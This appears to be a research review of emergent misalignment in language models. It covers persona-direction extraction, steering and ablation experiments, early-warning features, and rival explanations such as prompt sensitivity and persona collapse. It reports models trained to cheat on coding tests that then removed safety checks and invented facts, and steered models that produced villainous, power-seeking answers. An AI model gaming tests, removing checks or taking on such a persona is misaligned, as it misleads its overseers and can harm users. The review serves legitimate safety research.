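Nadaf also reports that the shared core contains 89% to 94% of each domain's persona subspace. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the core was fitted to those same subspaces. Merging four completely unrelated subspaces in this way would give about 50%.

The overlap between cores is more informative. The persona core's overlap with the style core is 0.182, well under the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance. If "reckless" were only a way of writing, and the style prompts covered that way of writing, the persona core would lie mostly inside the style core and the overlap would be close to 1. The persona directions are therefore not just the measured style directions. The overlap of 0.097 with topic also makes it unlikely that they simply encode a subject.

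But 0.182 is still more than 100 times the random level, and it is an average over eight directions, so the total is about 1.46. Nadaf notes that only the first one or two of the eight angles contribute appreciably, so one or two directions in the persona core must lie largely inside the style core. The average also weights every direction equally, although the strongest direction in each domain accounts for 43% to 50% of the squared size of the persona differences, going by the ranks Nadaf reports. If that direction is among those shared with style, style explains much more than 18% of the effect. Nadaf also acknowledges that other persona or style prompts might have put the boundary between persona and style in a different place.

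### Other things the difference could reflect

Keeping the answer the same removes the difference in content, but the two system prompts still differ in wording and slightly in length. Writing **p** for whatever trace the prompt's wording leaves on later tokens, the measured difference is roughly:

**v** ≈ (**s**⁺ − **s**⁻) + (**p**⁺ − **p**⁻)

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured such traces in several small models, including two from the Qwen2.5 family. In a similar procedure, Xiang placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and compared the activations along that text. Even changing a single word in the prompt left a difference. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as *t* to the power −0.55 to −0.7, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt, so each doubling of the distance reduced it by about a third. Any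 change to a prompt can therefore shift the activations on later text, so a shift alone is not evidence that the model represents a different speaker.

Agreement across domains partly addresses this objection, since an arbitrary change of wording would be unlikely to produce the same directions in medicine and in code. However, the persona prompts are all variations on reckless and careful, so a direction that represents the meaning of "reckless", whoever it refers to, would also recur in all four domains. Neither the style control nor the topic control tests for this. A better control would apply the same words to someone else, for example by mentioning that the user's brother gives reckless advice.

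In an experiment in *As X, Do Y* (2026), 16 of 24 replies contained a recognizable marker of the persona when the prompt included a persona description, and only one did without it. Removing the persona's contribution from the activations at the last position of the prompt, at one layer, still left 15 replies with a marker. The model seems to keep attending to the description as it writes, instead of setting the persona once before it begins. Nadaf's difference could partly come from the same continued attention to the description.

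A model that looks back at a description this way might still play the character described. Nadaf did not test descriptions learned in training, where the distinction matters more because the prompt contains no description to look back at.

The choice of answer may also affect the result. A well-behaved assistant wrote the answer under a neutral prompt, so it probably fits the description of a careful writer better than that of a reckless one. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a mismatch between the description and the text rather than the reckless character. Repeating the extraction with a mix of good and bad answers would help separate the two.

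### From a description to a character

Nadaf's extraction is a useful starting point for the first link in the chain. Changing only the description of the speaker changes the activations on identical words, in a similar way across four unrelated domains. But the link concerns the answers a model gives as itself, and the model never answered under either description during the extraction. Nadaf states that the result shows the model encodes the description, not that it would act on it, and tested the effect on behavior separately by removing and adding the directions.

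The extraction can't establish the second link either, because a reckless description moves the activations along Nadaf's directions by construction. A better test would keep those directions and measure whether a different kind of description, such as a passage about AI systems turning on people, also moves the activations along them.

Nadaf's prompts describe a writer who gives reckless guidance, and they don't mention AI. Dangerous AIs in fiction are often patient, competent and careful to hide their intentions, which is the opposite of reckless. A description of such an AI might therefore shift the activations in some other direction, or even toward the careful end of Nadaf's contrast.

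The work also comes from a single independent author and covers one model, and nobody has replicated the extraction. It is also unclear where the structure comes from. The EPFL results make pretraining a plausible source, but they concern different models and a different method. Nadaf used a post-trained assistant, and the extracted directions partly overlap with the direction for its default assistant character. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model, or on checkpoints from different stages of post-training, the most valuable remaining measurement.

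## Testing whether a direction causes and predicts misbehavior

Nadaf extracted directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one, but extracting them did not show that they affect what a model does. To test that, researchers can add a direction to a normal model and see whether it is enough to cause misbehavior. They can also remove the direction from a misaligned model and measure how much misbehavior remains, which shows how far the misbehavior depends on it. A direction can be enough to cause misbehavior without being necessary for it, or the reverse.

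### Adding a direction, and what the controls are for

Nadaf ran the first test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with no fine-tuning, adding α*s* **v** to the residual stream **h** at three middle layers. Here **v** is the leading persona direction at each layer and *s* is the typical length of **h** there, so α = 0.30 moves the activations by 30% of their usual length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

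| Strength (α) | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction | Coherent answers, persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98.1% |

At a strength of 0.50, the misalignment rate fell to about 5% because only 4.7% of the model's answers were still coherent. Of those, 87.4% were misaligned. Because incoherence can hide misalignment, researchers set a limit on the share of incoherent answers, often 10%, and ignore results beyond it. Nadaf fixed the usable range at strengths of 0.30 and below before running the experiment.

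The random direction had the same length as the persona direction and was added at the same layers. This control shows that adding just any direction of that length would not misalign the model. But it is a weak control, because most random directions barely affect what a model writes. At a strength of 0.50, 86.9% of answers were coherent with the random direction, compared with 4.7% with the persona direction. A fairer control would be an unrelated direction that disrupts the model as much as the persona direction does.

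In the table, the persona direction produced no misaligned answers at 10% of the usual length, so a self-description that raised it by only that much might not change behavior on these questions. The direction could still affect behavior in combination with other changes that the self-description causes.

The exact rates also depend on how they are calculated. Nadaf gets 45.4% by averaging over groups of questions and leaving out answers close to the topic of the bad training data. Averaging over individual answers and including those close to the topic gives 58.3% from the same text.

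### Steering GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with each of their ten features at every token, keeping incoherence within the 10% limit. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model's responses resemble a cartoon villain's. Its response to a prompt offering a single wish was unlimited control over the lives of all people, and the religion it designed in response to another prompt included ritual sacrifice. Subtracting the feature suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad advice.

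The subtraction result is more convincing than the addition result. Wang and colleagues picked the ten features from 1,000 candidates largely because adding them raised the misalignment score on the same 44 questions, and the top scorers in a pool that large score high partly by luck. Selecting them this way did not guarantee that subtracting them would help models with different training data.

On a broader set of questions, the features caused different kinds of misbehavior. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make its answers less accurate. Adding the sarcasm/satire feature (#31) did produce factual errors. Since models trained on bad advice also make factual errors, the toxic persona feature can't account for everything they learned. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of any one feature. Models trained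 on insecure code were more likely to mention control or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

The main misalignment score ignores honest mistakes. With a score for factual errors, another feature would probably have topped the list.

The assistant persona feature (#-1) had different effects in the two tests. In OpenAI's December 2025 experiments, adding it at 0.4 times the typical length of the activations brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherence was also below 1%. Every other protective feature that restored good behavior made the models less coherent. But subtracting many of these features did little to misalign the original GPT-4o.

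Strengthening a feature may correct misalignment even if losing that feature didn't cause it. For example, strengthening the habit of clear, practical explanation might suppress a toxic character that arose in some other way. Suppose that describing a model as dangerous makes it behave badly, and adding the assistant persona feature restores good behavior. This would not show that the description worked by weakening that feature.

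### Steering models with public weights

Vetter and colleagues repeated the test on four open-weight models. For each feature they had picked by label, they tried several strengths and kept the highest misalignment rate within the same coherence limit. They started from the models fine-tuned on good answers and sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
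|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The last column gives the result for the worst of the three fine-tuning topics. For Llama and Qwen, Vetter and colleagues report lower maximums in their summary than in their results by topic. The summary's figures would make steering look slightly stronger than fine-tuning in Llama.

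In total, 25 of the 126 chosen features caused misalignment. The feature behind the 62.08% figure responds to attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Adding it made Gemma 3 output descriptions of itself as a harmful assistant, along with cruel plans that were sometimes labeled hypothetical. On the same question, the strongest Gemma 2 features produced other misbehavior, including a demand for worship, rigid rules about gender and political rallying speeches.

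Vetter and colleagues' comparison with random features is stricter than Nadaf's. They drew 50 random features per model from the same 200 that fine-tuning had raised most, and tuned their steering strengths too. The highest misalignment rates for these features averaged 0.06% for Gemma 2, 0.06% for Llama and 0.20% for Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the features chosen by label. Since the random features had also grown stronger in fine-tuning, growth alone doesn't give a feature the power to misalign a model. The figures leave out Gemma 3, which had by far the largest steering effect.

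Subtracting some features worked well. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature labeled "Megalomaniacal Declarations" lowered misalignment to about 1% after all three kinds of bad training. In Gemma 3, subtracting one labeled "AI Colonization Briefing" also worked after all three. This label is only a short summary of the text that activates the feature. It suggests a link between misalignment and stories about AI taking over, but nobody has tested whether a description of dangerous AI raises the feature's activation.

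How strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well it could suppress it. The features that most strongly misaligned Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behavior across the three topics. Adding features that fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well as subtracting harmful ones. In Llama, for instance, adding a feature for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.92% to 1.67%. If a description acts through several persona features at once, a test that removes only one could therefore miss its effect.

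### Removing directions during and after training

Steering changes a model after training, but Nadaf also tested whether a model can become misaligned during training without its persona directions. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting up to four persona directions out of the residual stream at each of three layers, for every token and every training step. The projection also stopped the training signal from passing back through those directions. Nadaf then tested the model with the projection off, so the results reflect what the model had learned.

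| What the experiment removed | Misaligned answers | Without removal | With a random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona directions in the activations, during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Persona directions in the weight gradient, during training | 26.6% | 26.7% | — |
| Persona directions in the activations, after training | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |

The first row, the most dramatic result, is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs, with no misaligned answer in any of the 83 question groups. Misalignment was only 0.024% after a second pass through the training data, and 0.0% when Nadaf used extreme-sports advice instead. The persona directions partly overlap with the model's default assistant direction, but projecting out only the part that doesn't overlap also gave 0.0%.

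For the second row, Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. This kept training from changing two kinds of weight matrix in ways that write directly along the persona directions, but it had no effect. This is probably because the original weights can already write along those directions, so training only has to change the inputs to those weights, which the projection still allows. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, so each can be compared only with its own control.

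Editing the weights after training didn't work either. After one such edit, adding the persona direction at the same strength as before, 0.15, restored the model's preference for misaligned answers. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of the result lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

The experiment in the third row of the table is the closest to a direct test of the claim about self-description. It removes the directions from an already misaligned model while the model answers. Misalignment fell by 36%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 52%. If fine-tuning takes the place of the description in the mediation formula, the share of the effect that runs through the directions is (27.9 − 17.7)/27.9, or a little over a third. This is an approximation, because the formula requires holding the directions at their original level and Nadaf set them to zero.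 The rest of the effect may run through other directions, or projecting out the directions may be a weaker intervention once training is over.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a similarly partial effect in other Qwen2.5 models. Removing a misaligned model's own persona direction lowered its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. Adding one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining had a small effect, producing 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

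Surprisingly, subtracting the direction throughout training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, while subtracting random directions left it at or below the usual level. This result appeared in three training runs. Nadaf's explanation is that subtraction pushes the activations to the negative side of the direction, and training can compensate for that shift. Projection prevents this compensation because it erases whatever training adds along the direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues had used the reverse of this idea, adding a trait's vector during training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn the trait.

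### The loss of the trained behavior

If the persona directions only spread bad behavior from one topic to others, a model trained without them should still give reckless financial advice while behaving well elsewhere. Before the experiment, Nadaf required that model's share of reckless financial answers to stay within five points of the ordinary fine-tuned model's 90.2%, but it fell to 0.0%.

That weakens the claim that the directions are specific to *broad* misalignment, because a model that had learned nothing from the bad data would also score 0.0% on unrelated questions. The projection may have kept the model from learning the bad behavior at all, as well as from generalizing it. Nadaf points out that being a reckless adviser is arguably one part of being a reckless character, so perhaps no intervention could remove one and keep the other. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation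 from a general failure to learn.

The measure of the trained behavior adds to the problem, because Nadaf counted a financial answer as reckless if it scored below 50 on the same alignment scale used for broad misalignment. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere must push this measure toward zero, so the collapse of the trained behavior isn't a separate finding. A model trained on good advice kept 100% of its behavior under the projection, but the measure guaranteed that result too.

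The projection may also have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. Asking the projected model to play a villain would test this, but Nadaf did not do so. In a related experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a shared set of weight directions that misaligned models had used. A measure of the model's ability to write as a capable bad author fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the same restriction on random weight directions left it at 9.56. This makes the concern serious, although the original projection had not simply broken the model, since its coherence scores rose.

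The random control is also inadequate here, because four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of a model's activity, while the persona directions carry much more. A fair comparison would remove four directions that carry as much activity but serve some other purpose. Until someone does that, the result shows only that the persona directions matter for learning to give bad advice, not that bad advice spreads through them.

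### Warning signs before behavior changes

If a persona direction helps cause misbehavior, its activity might also reveal a problem before the model's answers do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The most relevant features could classify a model accurately from its activations on a single test question, though less accurately when the question was unrelated. Wang and colleagues had also used nine of the misaligned models to select the features, so this test is less demanding than it seems.

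Wang and colleagues ran a better test by varying the share of insecure code or bad health advice in training sets of 6,000 examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score became noticeable only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. That fits Nadaf's table, in which small amounts of a persona direction had no visible effect and larger amounts had a big one. But such a feature is useful as a warning only if it rarely rises after harmless training. GPT-4o's feature met that condition on datasets of correct examples, whereas Arditi and Chen saw similar features rise in small models trained on good medical advice.

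Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests. The resulting model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test. Its toxic persona feature was still more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models. On other tests, the model more often removed safety checks, invented facts about events after its training, and gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have.

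Adding the toxic persona feature to ordinary GPT-4o increased the second and third of these behaviors, but not the false answers about tools. The feature was therefore a useful warning sign that a model had become more deceptive about tools, even though adding it alone did not cause that deception.

A direction might also help to judge a dataset before anyone trains on it. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model then predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved for every set of wrong advice and got worse for almost every set of correct advice. This may explain why fine-tuning on wrong advice raises the feature, since raising it makes the bad answers easier to produce. The change in prediction distinguished wrong advice from correct advice with a score of 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 when averaged over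 6,000, where 1 is perfect. Drake and Eberstadt used a related measure to correctly rank four bad datasets by how much misalignment they caused, though a random ranking would be correct one time in 24.

Nadaf's forecasts start from the first training step. For each test question, Nadaf chose one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length and computed the margin:

*M* = log P(misaligned answer | question) − log P(aligned answer | question)

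A rise in the margin *M* means the misaligned answer has become relatively more likely. The first training update moves the weights in the direction *u* = −sign(∇*L*), where *L* is the model's prediction error on the training set and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to every weight. The product ∇*M*·*u* forecasts how that update will change the margin. Nadaf trained models on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material, and measured the margin at six points up to step 375. Across 75 groups of questions, the correlation between the forecasts and the actual changes was between 0.77 and 0.80.

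These correlations are high, but they mostly reflect which questions are easy to shift, whatever the training data. A forecast made from one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well. Ordinary chat data pushed the margin toward misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. When the trained models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and those trained on the teaching version gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of what the data's intent would suggest. But on individual questions, insecure code pushed about 7% harder than the teaching version on average.

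A more basic limitation is that the forecast doesn't use the persona directions. It links the training data directly to a preference between answers, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the effect passes through a persona.

In Vetter and colleagues' four models, how much a feature's activity rose after bad training also did not correlate with how much misalignment the feature caused when added. The two-step search that Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* first selects the features whose activity differs most between two models, so it would miss a feature with a small rise and a large effect. The lack of correlation also means that we cannot estimate how much a description will change behavior through a persona feature from how much it raises that feature.

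### Reversing misalignment with harmless data

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least by the usual tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. They report using 120 examples in total, though 35 steps of four would make 140. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

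The toxic persona feature became less active as the score fell, as expected if it helps cause the misbehavior. But the recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated data seems to have reduced the spread of misbehavior to other tasks more than it reduced the insecure coding itself. In that model, the toxic persona feature also stayed above its original level. Misalignment can persist but appear only in response to particular cues that standard questions don't contain, so a feature that stays raised is a reason to keep testing a model even when its score is close to zero.

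## Checking whether the direction stands for a character

Adding the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o behave badly, and subtracting it from misaligned models improves them, but neither result shows that the feature represents a character. Both results would also occur if the feature made the model read every question as a request for something nasty, or if it marked harmful content regardless of who was speaking. A self-description such as "you are dangerous" is about the speaker, so if the feature doesn't represent the speaker, the statement has no special connection to it. Several accounts explain emergent misalignment without a change of character, and they make different predictions about a model that is told it is dangerous.

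### Following the prompt too closely

Wyse, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment as prompt sensitivity*, propose that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model more responsive to cues in the prompt and more likely to see hostile intent there. Asking their insecure-code models to be evil reliably produced misaligned answers, and asking them to be helpful, harmless and honest often reduced such answers. The original model and models trained on secure code mostly lacked this sensitivity. The insecure-code models also rated the neutral test questions as more misaligned than the other models did, and they tended to give more misaligned answers to the questions they rated as more misaligned. On this account, the model interprets a question about its one wish as a request for a villainous answer, and gives one.

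In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect without fine-tuning, by putting narrow harmful examples in the prompt. With 16 examples, misalignment rates ranged from 1% to 24%, depending on the model and the subject, and some misalignment appeared with only two. Larger models were typically more susceptible. They explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow context. Telling models to prioritize context raised the misalignment rate, and telling them to prioritize safety lowered it.

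That fits the instruction-following account, but it fits the persona account about as well. If examples in a prompt are evidence about the Assistant's character, a model that gives the prompt more weight will also give that evidence more weight.

A better test would use instructions with no moral content. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave the original GPT-4o, a secure-code version and an insecure-code version a shuffled table matching letters to numbers and asked for the number beside one letter. Each model answered correctly 300 times out of 300. Because the original model already scored perfectly, the test could have shown a decline in instruction-following but not an improvement.

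The best defense of the persona interpretation is that adding the direction misaligns a model that has had no harmful fine-tuning, even though the questions are unchanged. However, the added direction might make the model treat those questions as hostile. Nadaf's directions are less open to this objection because they come from descriptions of the person writing the answer, with the user's question kept the same.

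If the instruction-following account is right, "you are dangerous" in a system prompt works like a mild version of "be evil". The effect should be strongest when the wording sounds like an order, and should shrink when the prompt also asks for safe behavior. A description the model learned in training should matter much less, because a neutral test question contains no cue to follow. To separate the two accounts, researchers could train a description into a model, then have the model answer neutral questions and rate the intent behind each question. If its answers became more misaligned while its ratings stayed the same, that would count against Wyse and colleagues' explanation.

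### Damage to the characters a model can play

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. In the persona selection model, by contrast, fine-tuning moves the Assistant toward a darker character and leaves the model's other characters intact.

To test for damage, Costa and Vicente told GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models to play 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. They tested each model in its original form and after training on secure or insecure code. Each character rated 30 statements from a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per statement. If fine-tuning had changed only the Assistant, the other characters should have answered much as before.

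Three of their measures need a definition:

- Robustness is one divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings. It is high when a character gives the same answer each time.
- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings, calculated for each statement and then averaged. It is high when the characters disagree.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution of ratings, *Q*, is from a reference distribution *P*. It is the sum of *P*(*r*) log₂[*P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*)] over the six ratings *r*, in bits, and is zero if the distributions match.

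| Result | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4o's ratings that were 0 or 5 (19% originally) | 48% | 73% |
| Average divergence from the original models' ratings | 0.57 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Average change in robustness | −60% | −75% |

The original models differed from one another by 0.19 bits on average, so training on insecure code changed the ratings by far more than the usual difference between models. It also made some answers less consistent. In GPT-4o, the ten ratings of one statement by one character differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after training on secure code and none in the original model. A personality questionnaire gave similar results, and none of the four models became detectably worse on a test of general knowledge.

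Training on secure code accounts for most of the loss in robustness, which weakens the robustness figures as evidence for collapse. Susceptibility also rose after training on insecure code, by 70% on average, which means the characters' average answers moved further apart. One would expect collapsing characters to become more alike. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to the characters jumping between the ends of the scale instead of using the middle, so "coarsening" might describe this result better than "collapse".

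Their evidence from inside a model addresses this more directly. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction, the participation ratio is:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio (PR) is 10 when variance is equal along ten directions and 1 when all of it lies along one. Moving every character the same distance toward "evil" leaves PR unchanged, because the calculation first subtracts the average. At the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower in the model fine-tuned on insecure code than in the original, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage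 point.

This result comes from one model and one training run per dataset. On open-ended questions, the model's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after training on insecure code. The secure-code model is a fair control for that loss of coherence, but the result needs to be repeated in a model that still writes coherently after training.

Costa and Vicente also had three of the original models play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, whereas the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, kept both ratings high and raised their ratings of other values. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning selects a gang enforcer. It is weaker evidence against a deceptive character, who would claim to value care and fairness, and some models misbehave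 while calling themselves aligned.

Damage and a change of character can occur together, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge. Two of OpenAI's results suggest that damage isn't the main cause: steering alone misaligned the original GPT-4o, and brief training on good data reversed most of the misalignment, which would be surprising if the model had lost its characters. Giving the questionnaire to a steered model would be a useful next step, since steering might coarsen the characters too.

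The collapse account gives no reason to expect lasting damage from telling a model in a prompt that it is dangerous, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If training on such descriptions did cause collapse, the tour guide's answers would become more extreme and less stable along with the Assistant's. Under the persona account, the change would mainly be in the answers the model gives as itself, so researchers could tell the accounts apart by testing the model in several unrelated roles.

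### Harmful features close to the trained ones

*Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment by how features are arranged inside the model. Because the model has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, and strengthening one feature also strengthens others with similar directions.

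In the simplest case, fine-tuning adds an amount δ along the direction **v**ₜ of the trained behavior. The measured strength of a harmful feature with direction **v**ⱼ then changes by:

δ(**v**ₜ · **v**ⱼ) = δ cos θ

If the angle θ between the two directions has a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units of "write insecure code" also adds 3 units of the harmful feature. This follows from the angle alone, whether or not the feature stands for a character.

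The position of a question's activations before fine-tuning also seems to matter for whether the model gives a misaligned answer afterward. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen 2.5 models on test questions before harmful fine-tuning and measured them along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements alone explained 22% to 52% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. They also found that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them.

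The regression uses random directions, which don't stand for characters, so it doesn't need a persona direction. But 150 random directions together carry a lot of information about a question, possibly including what sort of speaker it calls for. The regression also predicts differences between questions, while the persona account is mainly meant to explain why the average gets worse.

A result that Costa and Vicente cite is harder for the persona account to explain. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a question's distance from the center of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful answers afterwards. When they prompted a model to play an evil persona, distance related to harmful answers differently. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, the two patterns should match. The difference also makes it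 risky to infer the effects of describing a model as evil from experiments that fine-tune it on bad advice.

Nadaf found that ordinary chat data pushed harder toward misaligned answers than insecure code did, which also fits a general geometric effect better than a response to malice. Insecure code with its prompts and answers scrambled pushed harder still, even though scrambling removes most of the evidence about who would give such an answer to such a request. The first training update on the scrambled code had a cosine of 0.0316 with the direction in weight space that favors misaligned answers, compared with 0.0192 for the unscrambled code and about 0.000003 for a random direction. Training on almost any real text seems to push a little toward misaligned answers.

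Nadaf also tested a prediction from the strongest form of the persona account. If a model could change its estimate of the author's character with almost no effect on its loss, the error that training minimizes, then the loss should stay nearly flat along some direction. Nadaf found no such direction. The loss curved about seven times as steeply along the persona directions as along random ones.

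The persona side has two good replies, the first of which is the teaching control. If closeness to "insecure code" were enough to cause broad misalignment, the same code would cause it whatever the user's reason for requesting it. In the original tests, it didn't when the user requested the code for teaching. Supporters of the geometric account can answer that unrequested security holes also activate a feature for deceit, and that this feature is the one close to other harmful features. That is plausible, but a feature for deceit by the speaker is already nearly a persona.

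The second reply is that bad data from several subjects causes more broad misalignment than the same amount from one. Nadaf divided a fixed quantity of bad examples among four domains and found more broad misalignment than merging separately trained weight changes or mixing in harmless data could explain. This fits the character account, because reckless advice about medicine, money, sports and code is stronger evidence of a reckless person than reckless advice about medicine alone. The geometric account might explain the result too, since training on four domains would reinforce what they share and partly cancel their differences.

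*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) shows why training would favor a broad change under either account. A model can learn to misbehave in only one domain, but in the paper's experiments this required an extra penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which fit the data with lower loss and was more robust to small changes to the model.

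If the simple geometric account is right, the effect of telling a model that it is dangerous should depend on the words and hardly at all on whom they describe. "You are dangerous" and "the model you replaced was dangerous" contain similar concepts, so they should activate similar neighboring features. If the persona account is right, the first sentence should have a much larger effect than the second. This comparison is easy to run, and it would also show whether a persona direction tracks the speaker or just the presence of danger in the text.

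### One misaligned character or several

Persona directions may represent characters even if there is no single "misaligned persona". OpenAI's sarcasm features suggest there are several such personas, and an experiment with swearing adds one that is crude but mostly harmless.

In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a researcher asked a model about random Wikipedia topics and had another model rewrite the answers with swear words while keeping the facts. Two models then screened out rewrites that had become hostile or inaccurate. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 of the remaining rewrites changed how it answered the standard misalignment questions. It asked for the FBI's file on The Doors when offered one wish, and it often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage, when asked how it would rule the world.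 Some answers were worse, including a demand for help finding a woman who had left the speaker.

The judge model scored many of these answers as badly misaligned. For example, it gave 10 out of 100 to a profane but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault. The researcher switched to a new judge and told it to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The researcher then read the 75 answers that scored worst and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and two that were selfish. A model trained on the original, polite answers produced no malicious ones.

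The researcher concluded that all the answers suited "the type of person who swears a lot", and took this as support for the persona account. That reading is reasonable, but the researcher arrived at it after seeing the answers, and almost any consistent set of answers suits some type of person. The swear words themselves could also explain part of the result, because each one makes rude text more likely to follow. The researcher proposed a good test of this, which is to give the original model the start of a profane answer, up to the first swear word, and let it continue. If its answers are as crude as the fine-tuned model's, the fine-tuning may have taught the model little more than to start swearing.

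The experiment didn't measure activations, so we don't know whether swearing raises the same features as bad advice. Nadaf found that separately trained misaligned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 expected by chance. But those models were all trained on reckless advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, which is a narrow range of bad behavior. A model told that it is dangerous might adopt the character of a cold strategist or a ranting villain, and the two might not raise the same features.

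### Questions, judges and thresholds

The judge's bias against swearing is an example of a wider problem. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that many studies of humanlike failures in AI make claims that their methods can't support. They object that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 test questions, and some fewer than 10. They also object that the usual instructions for the judge include "I am worried it might be harmful", which could bias the judge toward finding harm.

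Their own experiments show how much the scoring matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless datasets: 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, and 200 correct answers that mention excrement. They then scored each of the fine-tuned models' answers in several ways, along with answers from an earlier study's model trained on legal data. The table shows the effect of also counting an alignment score of exactly 30, just outside the usual cutoff, as misaligned.

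| Training data | Judge | 30 doesn't count | 30 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal data | GPT-4o mini | 26.87% | 42.00% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% |
| Excrement | GPT-4o mini | 3.15% | 6.78% |
| Excrement | GPT-5 mini | 5.18% | 7.18% |

The legal model's rate changes by 15 points depending on how a score of exactly 30 is counted, because judges tend to give round numbers. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values, which is one reason Nadaf relied mainly on the probabilities of fixed answers. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives to each. The average is rarely exactly 30, so the choice of threshold rule no longer matters.

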